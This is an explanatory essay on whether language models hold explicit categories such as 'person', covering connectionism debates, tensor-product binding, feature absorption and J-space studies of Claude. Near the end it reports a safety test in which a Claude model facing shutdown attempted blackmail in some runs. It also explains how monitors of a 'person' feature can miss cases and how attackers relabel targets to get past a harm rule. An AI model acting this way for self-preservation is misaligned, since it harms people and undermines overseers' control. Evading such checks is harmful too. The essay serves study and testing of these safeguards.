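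A monitor for plans to harm people might depend on a direction that represents persons, but nobody has shown whether such a direction stays reliable through a long role-play. To find out, developers would need to test it both on unrelated examples like nurses and hammers and on whoever the conversation is about, such as a villager whom the characters have called a target for 40 turns.

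## Does it matter that the structure is distributed and not explicit?

If a model had a separate symbol for "person" that all its other processes used, nobody would need a probe to check whether it treats a villager as a person. Conventional programs can have such symbols, such as a database field marked "person: yes", which a programmer can read, change and trace to every rule that depends on it. In the late 1980s, when neural networks began to compete with symbolic programs as models of the mind, philosophers and cognitive scientists disagreed about whether thought requires symbols.

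### Thoughts with parts

Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, argued that it matters whether the structure is explicit. (Connectionism is the project of explaining the mind with neural networks.) Their best-known argument is that thought is systematic, meaning that the ability to think one thing comes with the ability to think related things. For example, anyone who can think that the dog chased the ball can also think that the ball chased the dog. A system of symbols explains this, because both thoughts contain the same symbols in different arrangements. A network with one node for each whole thought could have either node without the other.

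Inference raises the same problem. "The nurse sighed and the farmer left" implies "the nurse sighed". In a symbol system, a single rule covers this inference for every sentence of the form "P and Q". In the networks that Fodor and Pylyshyn describe, the node for "P and Q" activates the node for "P" only if training has linked the two, and training must link every other such pair separately.

They also make an argument about memory capacity. A person who knows how to add can in principle do an unlimited number of sums, and can manage longer ones with pencil and paper. A conventional computer can likewise get more memory without any change to its program, but adding units to a neural network changes its connections and therefore what it computes.

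Fodor and Pylyshyn write that it makes little difference to their case whether one unit or a population of units encodes a property. They care whether the representation of a thought has parts, and whether the processes that use it respond to those parts. The representation of a category could be distributed over a thousand units and still be such a part.

Their argument leaves connectionists with a dilemma, which *Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) sets out. If networks only associate representations that have no parts, they can't explain much of thinking. If their representations do have parts, a network is just one way of building a symbol system. Chater and Oaksford had already replied to the argument in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* (1990). They said connectionists had made many attempts to give networks structured representations, so structure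 could not be the main point of disagreement.

### Binding "dog" to "agent"

One of those attempts, the tensor product, shows how a distributed code can have parts. Smolensky described it in *Analysis of Distributed Representation of Constituent Structure in Connectionist Systems* (1987) and developed it further in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (1990). The method uses one vector for each word and one for each role in the sentence. To bind a word to a role, the network multiplies every number in the word's vector by every number in the role's vector. It then adds up the results for all the word-role pairs.

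Suppose that "dog" is (2, 1), "ball" is (1, 3), the agent role is (1, 1) and the patient role is (1, −1). (Here "agent" means whatever performs the action, so a ball can be one, and "patient" means whatever undergoes it.) For "the dog chased the ball", the sum is

$$\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\3&-3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

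Each of the four final numbers depends on both words, so no single unit holds "dog". But multiplying by the agent role and dividing by that role's squared length, which is 2, recovers the word:

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\4&-2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\text{dog}$$

The same calculation with the patient role gives (1, 3), or "ball". If the ball chases the dog, the four numbers are 3, −1, 4 and 2, so the two thoughts have different codes. Adding the word vectors without roles would give (3, 4) in both cases.

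This works perfectly only if the roles are at right angles, and with two numbers per role, only two roles can be. Adding a place, with the role (1, 0) and the word "park" as (4, 1), changes the answer for the agent from (2, 1) to (4, 1.5), which is "dog" plus half of "park". Smolensky calls this kind of overload graceful because accuracy declines gradually as the structure grows.

Fodor and Brian McLaughlin objected in 1990 that the parts of a tensor product aren't present in it. When someone writes "the dog chased the ball", the word "dog" is on the page, but the vector (2, 1) appears nowhere among 3, 1, 4 and −2. They argued that something that isn't present can't cause anything. *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) lists Smolensky's method among several proposed answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn and notes that it was generally unclear whether any of them succeeded.

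Interventions can test the objection. Adding the difference between "cat" and "dog", bound to the agent role, changes who did the chasing but not the ball. If later processes respond correctly to that change, the part has its own effect, even if its numbers don't appear separately.

### Which steps hold for transformers?

The argument from memory largely fails for transformers. They can process longer texts with the same weights, up to a limit, and can write down intermediate steps and read them back, as people do with pencil and paper.

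The claim that networks can't apply one rule to any content also looks too strong. For example, binding tags that LLaMA produced for sentences about coloured shapes mostly worked for linking people to countries. These tags are simpler than tensor products, because the model adds them to the words' activations. If one activation had to hold the whole sentence, addition wouldn't preserve who chased whom, but a transformer has a separate activation for each token.

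Models are only partly systematic. They confuse neighbouring pairs in the middle of a long list of who loves what, whereas a symbol system with enough memory would treat the tenth pair like the first. People would probably make such mistakes too, so the errors don't show that models lack structure that people have.

### No separate belief to point to

A network's long-term knowledge might not have separate parts, even if its current activity does. In 1990, the philosophers William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon described a small network that had learned to judge statements such as "dogs have fur" as true or false. The network stored all its knowledge in one set of connection weights, and each weight affected many answers.

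In everyday explanations, one belief can lead to an action while another plays no part. A woman may believe that a bakery sells good bread and that her friend works there, but go there today only to see her friend. Ramsey, Stich and Garon argued that nothing in the network corresponds to this, because no part of it stores a single statement that can be used without the others. They concluded that if human memory works the same way, beliefs as people ordinarily understand them don't exist.

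The description of the weights still fits current models fairly well. In Llama 2, for instance, researchers could not change the country associated with a city without also affecting the associated language.

But the argument doesn't extend to what a model takes from the text it is given. Swapping two tags made LLaMA place Bob in Paris instead of Bangkok, so researchers can change the link between Bob and Thailand and follow the effect. That makes the link close to a separate belief, though it lasts only as long as the text.

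### Features that split and features that disappear

Even if individual units don't correspond to concepts, directions in activation space might. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find such directions, but the results depend on the size of the autoencoder's dictionary. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into narrower ones in a larger dictionary. In a related problem called absorption, a broad feature remains but stops responding to some members of its category because narrower features respond to them instead.

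*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) shows both effects in experiments with dictionaries of nine sizes, trained on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. The table shows how often one model's best feature for the prefix "a" was active on four longer prefixes.

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
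| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the 2,048-feature dictionary, "ab", "ap" and "as" had their own features, and the general feature missed most of them. With 131,072 features, the general feature worked again alongside the narrow ones.

The preference for few active features can explain the gap. Suppose the directions for "person", "nurse" and "soldier" are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so a nurse's activation is (1, 1, 0) and a soldier's is (1, 0, 1). A dictionary with all three directions needs two active features for a nurse, with a total activity of 2. A dictionary with two mixed directions, person-plus-nurse and person-plus-soldier, needs one, with an activity of about 1.4. Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but a penalty on activity favours the mixtures, which leave no feature for persons in general. A researcher might conclude that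 the model has no such category, although both mixtures include the person direction. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries more active features, the dip in the table disappeared.

Peng and colleagues defend the idea that models have atomic features, which they define through the most compact dictionary. Suppose that a dictionary of M directions can rebuild every activation exactly, with at most K active at a time, and that the texts cover a rich enough range of combinations. They prove that no other dictionary can do this with fewer than K active features, and that any smaller dictionary must sometimes use at least 2K, so they count the M directions as the atoms. They compare using a different dictionary to inventing a word, "sidewalktree", for a view that someone sees every day, which saves effort until the person has to describe a tree on its own.

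The theory predicts that small dictionaries should recover the most common atoms and larger ones should keep them. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in all five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions, while most directions from principal component analysis had no match.

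These results make features look more stable than earlier work did, but they don't establish that the features are atoms. A match required a cosine of only 0.7, which allows two directions to differ by about 45 degrees. Peng and colleagues also treat the features of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, but a larger dictionary might split those too. Their theorem for nested categories, such as nurses within persons, guarantees when each feature is active but not its exact direction. They tested prefixes, places and species, but not persons or tools, and they didn't test the inner layers of a chat model.

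### Explicit as reportable

A category can also be explicit in the sense that a model can state it and use it for whatever task comes up. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for such representations in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. They took the idea from global workspace theory, which holds that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences.

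Their method estimates how much a small change in an activation would affect the words that the model produces now or later:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here h is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and the fraction measures its effect on the last layer at the same or any later token t′. The average runs over positions in 1,000 texts, so it reflects what the model tends to say across contexts. Combining J with the model's output weights gives one direction for each word in the vocabulary. "J-space" is Gurnee and colleagues' name for the set of activations that can be built from a few of these directions.

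In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The direction for "spider" was active in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped this direction for the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 similar questions, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5.

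They also built representations of concepts by other methods and split each into the part inside the J-space and the rest. They then swapped one concept for another using only one of the two parts.

| What they swapped | New item among the top five when the model names an item it has chosen | New answer ranked first on a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| J-space directions for the words | 88% | 60% |
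| J-space part of the concept | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept | 5% | 28% |

The J-space part accounts for only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept's variance in the naming test and 10 to 15 per cent in the other test. The researchers chose these directions for their effect on output words, which explains some of the J-space part's advantage but not why swapping "spider" for "ant" produces "6".

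Other processes use the same information without going through the J-space. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, or continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the named language to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the continuation stayed in fluent Spanish. The model has one form of information about the language that it can report and another that it uses to write, and researchers can change the first without changing the second.

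The J-space also provides a test of systematicity. If a concept is a reusable part, the same swap should work for every question about it. Anthropic's summary for general readers gives the example that once "France" is active, the model can retrieve its capital, currency or continent. The full experiment covered countries, months, animals and number words. The same kind of swap gave the right answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Some concepts are therefore reusable parts, at least to a degree, but the method doesn't show this for all of them.

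The readout also doesn't show how the parts fit together. It is a list of single words, so "dog", "ball" and "chase" could appear whether the dog chased the ball or the ball chased the dog. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this limit and think the model may well have further structure that a list can't capture. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on the work as neuroscientists in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*. They are not complete outsiders, because Anthropic's report changed partly in response to their questions.

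### "Do not harm persons"

An instruction such as "do not harm persons" does not define a person. Its effect depends on what the model groups under that word while processing a request, which may differ from the answer it gives when asked who counts as a person. Asking a model for its definition tests only what it can report, and in the case of the Spanish passage, changing what the model reported did not change how it wrote.

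There is some evidence that what a model is disposed to say also affects what it does. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a reflection on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it to ask for one. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on one benchmark. Suppressing the directions for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22. The experiment was about honesty, and nobody seems to have run a similar one on who counts as a person.

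A rule about persons may also depend on whether the model represents the person as real. In one safety test, Sonnet 4.5 acted as an email assistant and discovered that the executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers suppressed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180. In most of the remaining runs it still declined on ethical grounds, so representing the executive as fictional was only one reason it did not blackmail him.

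One could argue that a model only needs to agree approximately with people about what counts as a person. Nearly all requests involve clear cases, such as a neighbour or a nurse. People disagree about fetuses and corporations, but laws still protect persons, and courts settle the hard cases. A model that agrees with its users about as much as they agree with one another would be no worse in this respect than a human employee given the same instruction.

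The opposing argument is that rare and borderline cases decide whether such a rule works. Freiesleben points out that a training objective determines the best answer only for inputs that can occur in the training data. Two models can agree on all of those and differ on everything else. High average accuracy can also hide failures on rare inputs. Suppose a model gets 99.9 per cent of 999,000 clear cases right but only 60 per cent of 1,000 borderline ones. Its overall accuracy is 99.86 per cent, but the borderline cases, a thousandth of the total, produce 400 of its 1,399 errors.

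Which of these arguments is stronger depends largely on who selects the cases. For ordinary requests, where a mistake is easy to notice and correct, approximate agreement is probably enough. But someone who wants the model to cause harm will look for descriptions on which it fails, such as calling a man "the asset" or a character in a game, so average accuracy gives little protection. A single model may also serve millions of users, so the same misclassification can recur many times, whereas many employees would make different mistakes.

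A separate symbol for "person" would not settle the borderline cases, because some process would still have to decide when to apply it. It would make the decision easier to inspect and ensure that every rule used the same one. Without it, a monitor can fail even on clear cases. If a narrower feature has absorbed nurses, a monitor that watches the general feature for persons will miss them, even though the model itself treats nurses as persons. (A probe fitted to labelled examples avoids that particular gap, but it can stop working during a long conversation.)

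Developers can test the rule without finding the category. They could change only the target of a harmful request, from a nurse to a tenant, an enemy soldier, a man described as "the asset", a fictional villager, a corporation or a puppet. Different answers for the corporation or the villager might reflect disagreement among people. If the model refused to harm the tenant but not the man called "the asset", the rule would have failed on a case that people don't dispute.
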